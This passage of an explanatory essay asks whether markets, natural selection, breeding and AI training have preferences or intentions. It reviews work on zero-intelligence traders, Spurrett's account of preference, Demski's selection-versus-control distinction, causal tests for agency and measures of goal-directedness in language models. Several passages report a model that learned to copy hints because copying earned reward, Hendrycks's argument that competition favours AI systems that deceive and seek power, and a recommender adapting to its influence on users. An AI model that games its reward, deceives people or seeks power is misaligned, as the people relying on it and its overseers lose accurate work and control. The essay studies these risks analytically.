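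Becker took this as support for standard economics, because the theory's predictions for a whole market would hold even if it were wrong about individuals. The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew the opposite lesson in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). He argued that if random choice predicts falling demand just as well, then falling demand is no evidence that people maximise anything, and economists can't infer people's well-being from prices and quantities. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro, in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, also judge the claim that people behave "as if" they were rational to be a weak defence of rational choice theory.

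Shalizi also points out that Becker's account of producers relies on something close to a filter. Firms can't lose money forever, so when prices fall, those that can no longer cover their costs close and supply shrinks, whether or not any manager was trying to maximise profit.

### Traders that bid at random

Becker's shoppers take prices as given. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had therefore not removed rationality from the model. The model doesn't explain how prices form, and rational bargaining that it leaves out might be what sets them.

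Thirty years later, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, simulated random traders in a market that forms its own prices. They used a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a sale happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer program had a value for the good, and each seller program had a cost. In one version, the programs drew prices at random, regardless of these numbers. In the other, each buyer drew its bids at random between zero and its value, and each seller drew its asking prices at random between its cost and a fixed ceiling. This limit, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, prevented any program from trading at a loss.

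They measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer values a unit at 90 and a seller can supply it for 60, their trade creates a gain of 30, however the price splits it between them. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the results for five markets with different values and costs.

| Average efficiency (%) | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
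|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traders without the constraint | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random traders with the constraint | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Human traders | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs did better than people in three of the five markets. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the trading rule took one line of code, without memory or learning, and that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. They found many bugs, but fixing them did not change the result.

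The explanation is statistical. A buyer with a value of 150 draws bids at random from 0 to 150, so it outbids a buyer with a value of 70 more often than not. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs therefore tend to trade early, and their trades create the largest gains. Sunder also worked out a simple case with one buyer and one seller who ought to trade, and an unlimited number of others who ought not to. Even then, random bidding achieves about 80 per cent of the possible gain on average.

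Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the "budget constraint" is a rule about the trader rather than a limit on her money. A buyer who values a machine at 90 may have 500 to spend, and the auctioneer, who doesn't know her value, has no reason to stop her bidding 200. A rule that keeps her bids below 90 assumes that she never accepts a trade that would leave her worse off. On their reading, Gode and Sunder gave their programs a small amount of rationality and then credited the market's rules with what that rationality achieved.

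They also deny that prices settle. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people. Another critique, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, shows that the efficiency result depends on a detail of the auction's rules that earlier readers had missed. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) repeats Gode and Sunder's own point that individual programs' profits differed more from the predicted ones than people's did.

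Gjerstad and Shachat are right that the programs contain values and that the efficiency figures fall sharply without them. But a value can act as a limit without being a preference. A buyer program with a value of 90 is as likely to bid 89 as 10, although buying at the lower price would leave it far better off. It checks a bid against a limit, like the clerk who compares each mark with 70, and never compares two outcomes. Avoiding losses in this way falls well short of seeking the better of two gains, but it was enough to make the market as a whole look as though it were full of shrewd traders.

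### Preference as an internal state

If a crowd without preferences can produce orderly results, then we can't tell whether something has preferences without considering how it produces its choices. Spurrett, a philosopher at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, defines preferences as internal states that represent the expected value of outcomes or actions, and that a system uses to select what to do. On his definition, these states don't have to be conscious or consistent, and they may cover only some of an animal's options.

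Two of Spurrett's examples show how much a system can do without preferences. A car's air bag inflates when a sensor detects a sudden stop. Spurrett doesn't count the sensor's signal as a preference because it doesn't encode a value and nothing compares it with anything else. Sea slugs eat almost anything, including eggs, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses feeding. This stops them from eating their own eggs, which an observer might mistake for a preference, although nothing in the slug represents its eggs as bad food.

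In a contrasting case, researchers trained monkeys to choose between two targets by looking at one of them, with juice as a reward. Before each eye movement, the activity of cells in the part of the brain that controls such movements varied with the amount of juice expected from each target. So the brain held a value for each option before the monkey moved its eyes, in a place where those values could affect which target it looked at. Later work found that activity in such cells also reflected the value of social rewards.

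A shared scale allows trade-offs that a fixed order of priorities doesn't. If safety always overrides food, a starving animal will give up a large meal to avoid a tiny risk. Real animals often take more risks when they are hungry, because the value they place on an action changes with their needs. The discs in Sober's toy have no needs. They respond to the size of the balls without valuing it, and would always sort the same balls in the same way.

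The two accounts therefore give opposite answers about the sieve and the monkey. The sieve is perfectly consistent but has no preferences in Spurrett's sense. The monkey has them but may well be inconsistent, since nervous systems save effort by encoding values only roughly and relative to a shifting baseline. Spurrett's account gives the more sensible answer in both cases. Its weakness is that it relies on the idea of representation, which philosophers haven't agreed on. Spurrett says "tracking" would do instead, provided the state does the same job.

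His account also bears on trained models. He considers a system that evolution has given a policy, in the machine-learning sense, that ranks the actions available in each situation. He calls that "close enough to having preferences", even if the system never learns anything during its life. A language model's probabilities also rank its possible answers. But a tendency to produce one answer more often than another isn't yet an assessment of what either is worth, just as the green ball's strong tendency to fall isn't an assessment of the worth of falling.

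Spurrett treats the ability to learn from rewards as a sign of preferences in animals, because such learning involves comparing the reward an animal expected with the reward it got. A bee makes that comparison in its own nervous system. In GRPO, the training algorithm makes it, and the finished model can run without that algorithm. So the fact that rewards shaped a model doesn't by itself show that the model has preferences, though it may have developed its own internal values during training.

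### Intention as a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment, not just a strong preference. Suppose a driver can take either of two equally good roads home. She prefers neither, but she has to settle on one, and once she has, she stops comparing them and starts thinking about which lane to be in. She tends to keep this intention unless something gives her a reason to reconsider. She also has to work out how to act on it, and she rules out plans that would conflict with it.

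Bratman used an example of two bomber pilots to show that what people intend plays a role in their planning that what they merely expect does not. Both pilots want to help win a war. One plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. The other plans to bomb a weapons factory and knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Suppose each pilot is also considering a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. The first pilot has to drop that idea because it would defeat his plan, but the second has no such reason to drop it.

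The example resembles Sober's distinction between selection for a property and selection of its companion. In both cases, one result plays a role in the process and another comes along with it. The distinction in the toy depends on which property makes the ball fall, while for the pilots it depends on which outcome they represent in advance and arrange their other actions to bring about. A disc's causal structure favours small balls, but the disc doesn't look for another way to let them through if something blocks the holes.

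### From natural selection to the breeder

Darwin's examples of selection form a series in which first preferences and then intentions appear. Cold air that kills animals with thin fur has neither, mate choice and unconscious selection fall in between, and a methodical breeder has both.

Darwin described mate choice most fully in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought female birds favour the males that most excite or attract them, and that a peahen probably responds to the general effect of a peacock's train without examining each spot or consciously deliberating. Her choices help shape the trains of later peacocks, but she doesn't intend that. Mate choice may not always involve a preference either. If a hen's brain holds values for different males and compares them, she has preferences in Spurrett's sense. If any tail above a certain length sets off her mating behaviour, as any small dark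 speck sets off the frog's tongue, she is more like the air bag. Andersson's experiment with the widowbirds' tails showed which males succeeded, but either mechanism could have produced that result.

The owners of Darwin's pointers have both preferences and intentions, but their intentions stop at getting good dogs and breeding from the best.

| Case | What decides who breeds | Preferences among the candidates? | Intention to change the breed? |
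|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection by cold | The weather | No | No |
| Mate choice | The female's response to males | Only if she compares them by value | No |
| Unconscious selection | Owners who keep their best animals | Yes | No |
| Methodical selection | A breeder with a standard in mind | Yes | Yes |

All four can change a population in the same direction at the same rate. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich observe that human intentions make no difference to whether evolution by natural selection takes place, under its minimal definition. The biologist Richard Lewontin defined it by three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Both a dog show and a hard winter can meet these conditions. However, Boudry and Friederich think the selector matters a great deal for predicting what sort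 of animal will result.

### Engineers as breeders

They criticize a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Companies make many systems, keep and copy the successful ones, and drop the others. He concluded that competition will favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich answer that this conclusion follows only if selection is blind. Over generations, breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or stopping them from breeding. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, more so than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. Engineers decided which models to build and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different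 copies of itself and competing with rival models.

Boudry and Friederich don't equate domestication with safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. The two philosophers also accept that blind selection could take over if systems began to copy themselves without supervision, as feral animals breed without human control. If highly capable systems designed their own successors, Boudry and Friederich would still not call the selection blind, because the systems doing the selecting would have foresight. But the preferences behind the selection might no longer be human.

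People can control reproduction without intending everything that results from it. Engineers who write a reward for correct arithmetic act like methodical breeders. People who rate the answers they like, and customers who keep the chatbot that suits them best, act more like the pointer owners in Darwin's middle case. They have preferences about the answer in front of them, but may not wish or expect to change later models. AI development combines both kinds of selection.

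Even methodical breeding produces traits that the breeder didn't seek, such as the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes. Similarly, the model that Soubki and colleagues trained on arithmetic learned to copy hints because copying earned rewards, although no engineer had meant to reward it. Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers understand the inside of their models poorly, and compare them to breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous crops. They reply that poor understanding doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's general argument, but it is less reassuring when a particular reward happens to favour selfish or deceptive behaviour, since a model can learn such behaviour without any feral competition.

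### Treating things as agents

Wallace wanted biologists to stop describing selection as a chooser, but many of them find it useful to describe living things as agents with goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this practice, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. An observer treats something as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program does better to ask which move would help it win than to trace its code. Dennett also applied the stance to genes, and he held that having beliefs and desires requires nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

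He did exclude cases where attributing beliefs and desires adds nothing to what we can already predict. A lecturer could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and the lectern would behave as predicted, but everyone already knew it would stay put. Likewise, anyone who knows the size of the holes in Sober's toy can predict where the balls will go without supposing that the toy likes small ones.

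Biologists who use agent language say they find it useful. Gardner (2019) argues that usefulness justifies a scientific concept, and that the important question about agency is whether it helps biologists form testable hypotheses. For example, a biologist can predict Fisher's sex ratios by asking what a parent would do if she wanted as many grandchildren as possible. The right answer is to have daughters when males are in the majority, and the biologist can test this by counting. But the biologist can also derive the same prediction without the wish, by dividing offspring among parents, so the wish was shorthand by the standard that Darwin's letter to Gray suggests.

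Becker's shoppers show that a description can predict behavior correctly without being literally true. A correct prediction about bread sales doesn't show that the shoppers had a goal, and similarly, correct predictions about birds' broods don't show that the birds want grandchildren.

In 2009, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith went further and accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia", a readiness to see agendas and strategies everywhere in evolution. In *Agential thinking*, Walter Veit reports Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith gave no helpful examples or extended argument. Veit agrees that philosophers have seldom examined the dangers of this way of thinking.

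Boudry and Friederich give the example of cocker spaniels, whose ears spread because breeders like them. One could say that the dogs' genes cleverly manipulate breeders into copying them by making the ears irresistible. As a metaphor this isn't strictly false, but the scheming genes add nothing to the explanation. They conclude that talk of selfish genes is mainly useful where no real agent is doing the selecting. Where there is one, the metaphor can distract from the people whose preferences explain the result.

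### Whether selection has one goal

In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, asks whether statements that give organisms goals report objective facts, express a human bias or serve as a useful tool. He separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were, and in Quanta Magazine (2026) he is hesitant about the stronger claim. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who appears in the same article, distrusts definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency is all or nothing. Degrees of agency would fit Darwin's series well enough, but the cold air would still have no agency.

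Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) says "as if" talk requires *unity of purpose*. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, an observer can usefully treat something as an agent only if its traits work together towards one overall goal, much as explaining a person's actions by her beliefs and desires requires some unity in her mind. A warbler's wings, eyes and fear of hawks all help it to survive and reproduce. Organisms usually meet the condition, and genes and groups meet it less readily. Even within an organism, though, some genes get into more than their fair share of sperm while harming the animal that carries them, and to that extent the animal's parts work against each other.

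Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating selection itself as one. The second is common outside biology. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, notes that popular culture has "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. But if an agent must have a unified purpose, selection is not an agent. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests. Selection has made cuckoos' eggs look more like warblers' eggs, but it has also made warblers better at rejecting strange eggs, so a single agent responsible for both would be working against itself.

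Fisher's model also counts against the idea that selection has one goal within each population, to increase the number of young. Suppose every female has three young, however few males there are. A population of 50 males and 50 females then produces 150 young, and one of 10 males and 90 females produces 270. But with so few males, parents who have sons get more grandchildren, so selection pushes the population back towards equal numbers of males and females, and so towards fewer young. Each parent's sons or daughters can be explained as if she wanted grandchildren, but no comparable goal explains what happens to the population as a whole. Spurrett reports that Okasha himself denies that natural selection tends in general to optimise fitness.

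So the condition justifies treating most organisms as agents when explaining them, but it doesn't justify treating selection that way in general. It is also only a precondition, and meeting it doesn't show that something has preferences. An oak's leaves, roots and bark serve its survival and reproduction as well as a warbler's parts do, and an oak needn't represent the value of anything. Gradient descent has an even more unified "purpose" than the oak, since every step follows the slope of a single loss. If the loss is (*w* − 3)², an engineer can predict where *w* will end up by saying that the algorithm wants it to be 3, even though the algorithm never compares 3 with any other number.

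## Tests that tell a filter from a chooser

A process such as gradient descent can be predictable without having preferences, so predictable results are not enough to identify a chooser. Researchers have also looked at whether a system searches among options internally, whether its behaviour changes when its actions start to have different consequences, and whether a goal predicts its behaviour better than a rule does. These tests can give different results even for an ordinary spam filter.

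### One spam filter in three versions

Suppose an office uses software to keep fraudulent email away from its staff. It has three programs to pick from:

- The *fixed filter* gives a message 3 points for the word "prize", 2 for a link to an unknown website and 2 for a request for bank details. It blocks any message with 5 points or more, and nobody ever changes the points.
- The *retrained filter* starts with the same points. Every night, a training program adjusts them to reduce users' complaints about scams that got through and genuine messages that didn't.
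- The *informed filter* receives a description of what will happen to the messages it passes. For each message, it estimates the results of passing it and of blocking it, and does whichever has the better estimated result.

In an ordinary week, all three might block the same messages. Then the office announces that for the next month, everything the software passes will go to researchers who study fraud and want only scams. The fixed filter keeps blocking scams. On the first morning, the informed filter starts passing scams and blocking everything else. The retrained filter also blocks scams at first, but the researchers complain about the newsletters they receive, and after enough nights of complaints it passes scams too.

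### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, by the AI researcher Abram Demski (2019), argues that people use the word "optimiser" for two different things. A *selection* process tries many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. A typical search algorithm builds a complete candidate, such as a set of neural network weights, scores it, and then builds another. Trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters.

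A *control* process acts once, along a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly a thousand routes and keep the best one. Each correction affects where the missile is when it makes the next, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change anything. This also makes control harder to measure than selection. An observer can compare a selection process's output with a candidate picked at random, but can only infer what would have happened if the missile had taken another route.

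Demski discusses five examples, from a bottle cap to a chess program:

| Example | Senses and corrects? | Represents a target? | Searches among options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually, as a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not apparently | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, in a simple model | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

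The examples are hard to put in a single order. A plant does far more than a thermostat, but the thermostat stores its target and the plant has no obvious place for one. The chess program belongs on both sides of the distinction. It is a controller because it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski thinks things start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program, though he doesn't say exactly where.

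Demski also tried to make the boundary between selection and control exact. He considered whether selection gets a perfect score for every candidate while control gets only partial feedback, but gradient descent often works from imperfect estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He then considered whether earlier choices affect later ones only in control, but a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unchanging odds seems to have a control problem, because every pull costs money even though none affects the next. The best candidate was that only the end result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. However, Demski regards natural selection as obviously selection, and the results matter in every generation. In the end he suspected that he might be describing two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of thing, and admitted that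 he was still somewhat confused.

Demski's distinction doesn't separate filters from choosers, because both select. He calls a filter the most basic kind of selection, with only one round, but a chess program selects too. The difference is that cold air kills actual animals, whereas a chess program can reject a losing move without playing it, because it only represents the move and its outcome.

### Search inside the system

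Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Of Demski's five examples, only the chess program clearly qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching, so in their terms the cap has been optimised but is not an optimiser.

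Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is a fact about a system's structure and can't be inferred from its behaviour, because anything can be described as maximising something. For example, a brick perfectly maximises an objective that equals 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. That objective is as uninformative as the utility function an economist could write for Sober's toy.

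The definition is both too narrow and too broad for finding choosers. It leaves out a missile that represents its target and calculates its course from a formula, because nothing in the missile searches. It includes learning algorithms, because they search for parameters that score well, so the training program behind the retrained filter would count as an optimiser even if it only followed a slope downhill and never compared two results. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can yet simply look inside a large neural network and see whether it is searching.

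### Behaviour in new conditions

The 2026 essay *Optimisation* instead distinguishes two ways that something can come to achieve an outcome reliably. Predictions about how to achieve it may have guided the behaviour, or selection may have favoured behaviour that happened to achieve it. Bacteria get past an antibiotic because those that already resisted it survive, whereas a hacker gets past a system's defences by predicting how the system will respond.

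An observer should expect filters and choosers to behave differently in new conditions. A chooser, such as a hacker who meets an unfamiliar system, can study it and try another approach. A behaviour produced by selection tends to continue even where it no longer has the effect that made it common. The essay's example is the human appetite for ice cream, which can now damage the heart. Selected behaviour need not be intended, even when it reliably produces some result. But the essay also warns against assuming that a process that does little calculation now must be badly adapted, because a long history of selection may already have shaped it to work well.

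Prediction works only as well as the model behind it. If nobody updates the informed filter when the researchers' month ends, it will keep passing scams and the staff will now receive them, which can't happen with the fixed filter.

Many cases combine foresight with selection. Dog breeders use both, and so did AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looked ahead from each position and trained on the results. A reader of the essay suggested an art contest as another example. Its founder predicts that a contest will find good art, the artists predict what will win, and the contest then selects among the entries.

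A footnote in the essay weakens the distinction by counting behaviour as guided by predictions even if the system's designer made them. By that standard a bottle cap is predictive, since its designer foresaw what it would do, yet the cap can't adjust to a new bottle. The expectation that a predictive system will adjust to new conditions holds only when the system itself makes the predictions while it is running.

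### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned a similar idea into an experiment. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change size if someone widens the pipe.

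Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with a probability of 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, these probabilities swap. They also swap if the cheese is still on the right 90 per cent of the time but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four.

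The test then has four steps:

1. Draw what happens in one trial. The mouse's step affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese.
2. Beside each of these, write the rule behind it: how the mouse decides where to step, how often it slips, and how often the cheese is on the right.
3. Change one rule at a time, keep the others fixed, and let the mouse find out about the change, for example through many trials. If the mouse's own rule changes, draw an arrow to it from the rule that the experimenter changed.
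4. Cut links to find out why the mouse responded. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. If its steps no longer affect anything, it stops adjusting to the cheese too, so it was adjusting because of what its steps led to.

The step now counts as a decision and the cheese as its goal. A mouse that stepped to the right out of habit would have got as much cheese at first, but it would have kept stepping to the right whatever the experimenter changed.

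Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way and that the experimenter can set every rule at will. Few real experiments come close to meeting these assumptions. The result also depends on what the experimenter includes in the diagram. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. If a person and a robot share one goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into a single agent.

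The test doesn't depend on what, if anything, the mouse feels. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the definition for AI systems, on the understanding that it concerns function, not experience.

### Comparing a rule with a goal

Four years earlier, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed a way to judge a system purely by watching it. They turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. One description treats the system as a *device* and gives its response to each input. Another treats it as an *agent*, names a goal and predicts the actions that would best serve it, allowing for some mistakes. An observer who starts by thinking the two equally likely can then compare them by Bayesian updating:

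probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent description, and D is its probability under the device description. Suppose the points rule predicts each of the fixed filter's decisions with a probability of 0.99, while the goal of keeping scams out predicts each with a probability of only 0.9, because the filter sometimes blocks a genuine raffle. After 20 decisions, D is about 6.7 times as large as A, so the probability that the filter is a device has risen from 50 to 87 per cent.

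Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions made each move depend on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move, while the agent descriptions gave it one of the balloons as a goal. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was over 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was still more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The device description was more probable for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, though an observer might say it wanted to avoid walls.

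In harder cases, this method and the causal test give different answers. One network in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could choose good moves without looking ahead. A full description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing such a network as an agent. But if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would keep playing for more territory, so it wouldn't be an agent by the causal test.

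Kenton and colleagues make the related objection that the comparison considers only what a system does, so it can misclassify the well-fitting rock as an agent. They add that the comparison reveals little when a system makes only one simple choice, since no goal can describe that choice more briefly than "left" does. But an observer can often only watch a system, and the causal test is useless to someone who can't change anything.

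### How the three filters come out

| Test | Fixed filter | Retrained filter | Informed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or control | Selection in one pass | Repeated selection of points | Control, with a selection among predicted results |
| Selected or predictive | Predictive only through its engineer | Selected by complaints | Predictive |
| Internal search | No | Only in the training program | Yes |
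| Causal test | Not an agent | An agent only if retraining is included | An agent |
| Device or agent | Device | Device within a day, probably an agent over months | Agent |

The fixed filter and the informed filter are easy to classify. The retrained filter is harder because its points are as fixed as the fixed filter's during the day and change only at night. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement. So the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent and the finished policy generally doesn't.

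Whether to count the retraining as part of the system depends on what someone wants to know. A security officer worried about a new scam tonight should leave it out, since it can't help until tomorrow. Someone predicting how the filter will behave in a year should include it, because by then the filter will have moved towards whatever reduces complaints, which might mean passing scams to people who never complain.

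Kenton and colleagues describe a case that shows how an analysis can go wrong when it leaves out training. Some researchers had proposed that a recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build that model from past users' clicks, it already reflects how recommendations changed those users. If those users had reacted differently, both the model and the recommendations would have been different. The system can therefore adapt to its influence on people through its training data.

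Yet if the boundary is wide enough, almost anything useful becomes part of an agent. Even the fixed filter qualifies if we count the engineer who would rewrite it as part of the system. So does a population of animals if we count natural selection. If winters in a cold valley became mild, thick fur would stop helping and would become less common over generations. The population's fur would have changed because its consequences had changed, although nothing in the valley represents winters or fur. A system that responds to consequences can therefore pass the wide version of the causal test without being a chooser.

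The informed filter differs from the valley in that it responds before the new consequences have happened. Psychologists test for a similar difference with an experiment called *outcome devaluation*. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food worthless to it. The rat stops if it was pressing for the sake of the food, but carries on if it was pressing out of habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to do this with an agent built on a language model. After training, the researcher either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tells it that the outcome is now worthless.

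The office's announcement was a test of this kind, and only the informed filter passed. The difference would matter more if the office let its software pay every invoice it approved. The retrained filter would become stricter only after it had let some fraudulent invoices through and drawn complaints, whereas the informed filter could become stricter in advance.

Passing one such test isn't conclusive, because an engineer could add a line to the fixed filter that reverses its rule whenever the destination is "researchers". The paper on devaluation argues that, in general, simple tasks have many solutions, so behaviour alone reveals little about which one a system uses. A better test would use destinations the engineer hadn't thought of, such as a museum of junk mail or a printer short of paper. The informed filter could work out what to do with each, but the fixed filter would need a new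 line every time.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Language models can receive a goal in words, and researchers now try to measure how far they pursue it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores behaviour by how well one can predict it by assuming that it serves a given goal. The calculation includes models of behaviour at every level of skill, so an unskilled agent can still count as goal-directed.

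A poor result may still reflect a lack of skill and not a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly off. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model could average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and it actually averages 17 cm. It has made 2 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random, so its score is about 0.67. To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately.

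Most models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models tested were available in the spring of 2025, and today's far surpass them, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

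But the measure assumes there is a goal to pursue, so it can't show whether a system is a chooser. The fixed filter would presumably score 1, because it always does everything it can.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random serves the goal of finding cheese as well as a mouse that does anything else. The same is true of a stone that can't move, and of a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that better definitions can deal with some of these cases, and an experimenter could put cheese in the maze.

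Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, protein or relief from hunger, and each further detail adds another possible goal. Experiments can narrow the list. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which. Changing the surroundings separates the two goals, as it does Fodor's coextensive traits, but no finite number of mazes can rule out every alternative. That is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know exactly what a system is aiming at, but it matters less for telling a filter from a chooser, because a mouse that changes direction when the food moves is responding to consequences, whichever description of the food is right.

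Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that researchers usually apply these methods to one agent at a time. If two mice are after the same cheese and one turns away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on its guess about the other's reasoning, and the calculations soon become impractical.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) want a measure that helps people decide how closely to supervise an AI system. Their test covers purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, which courts and philosophers have long used to infer intent. On the scale for purpose in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system that only reacts gets 0, and one that sustains its own goals across different settings gets 4. Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality as a profile of behaviour, so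 their test can't rule out a reactive system that selection has shaped to behave as if it had a plan.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the inner workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it found its way through grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. They suspect that the model had learned a general association between keys and progress in games. The goal in the prompt explains why it fetched the key when it needed it, but picking up a useless key looks more like a habit left over from training.

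The researchers then trained a separate small network, a *probe*, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal within two steps of their true positions. A wrong move in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it, so the researchers checked the model's wrong moves against the reconstructed map. On average, about 58 per cent were right on that map, though some would match by chance because there were only four possible moves. The real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction did, at about 87 per cent against 83. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to requiring the probe to give a single position each for the model and its goal.

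They also found traces of plans. Another probe could predict the model's next five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases, using activity from before the model began to reason. Guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time.

To show that the map guides the moves, the researchers would have to change the map and see the moves change. They tried this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. At the points where the probes had read the map, replacing the activity in one layer at a time did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the description of the maze or just before the model gave its answer. The map that the probes found may therefore not cause the model's moves, just as the green paint on the small balls in Sober's toy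 does not cause them to fall.

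## How selection without preferences can produce systems that have them

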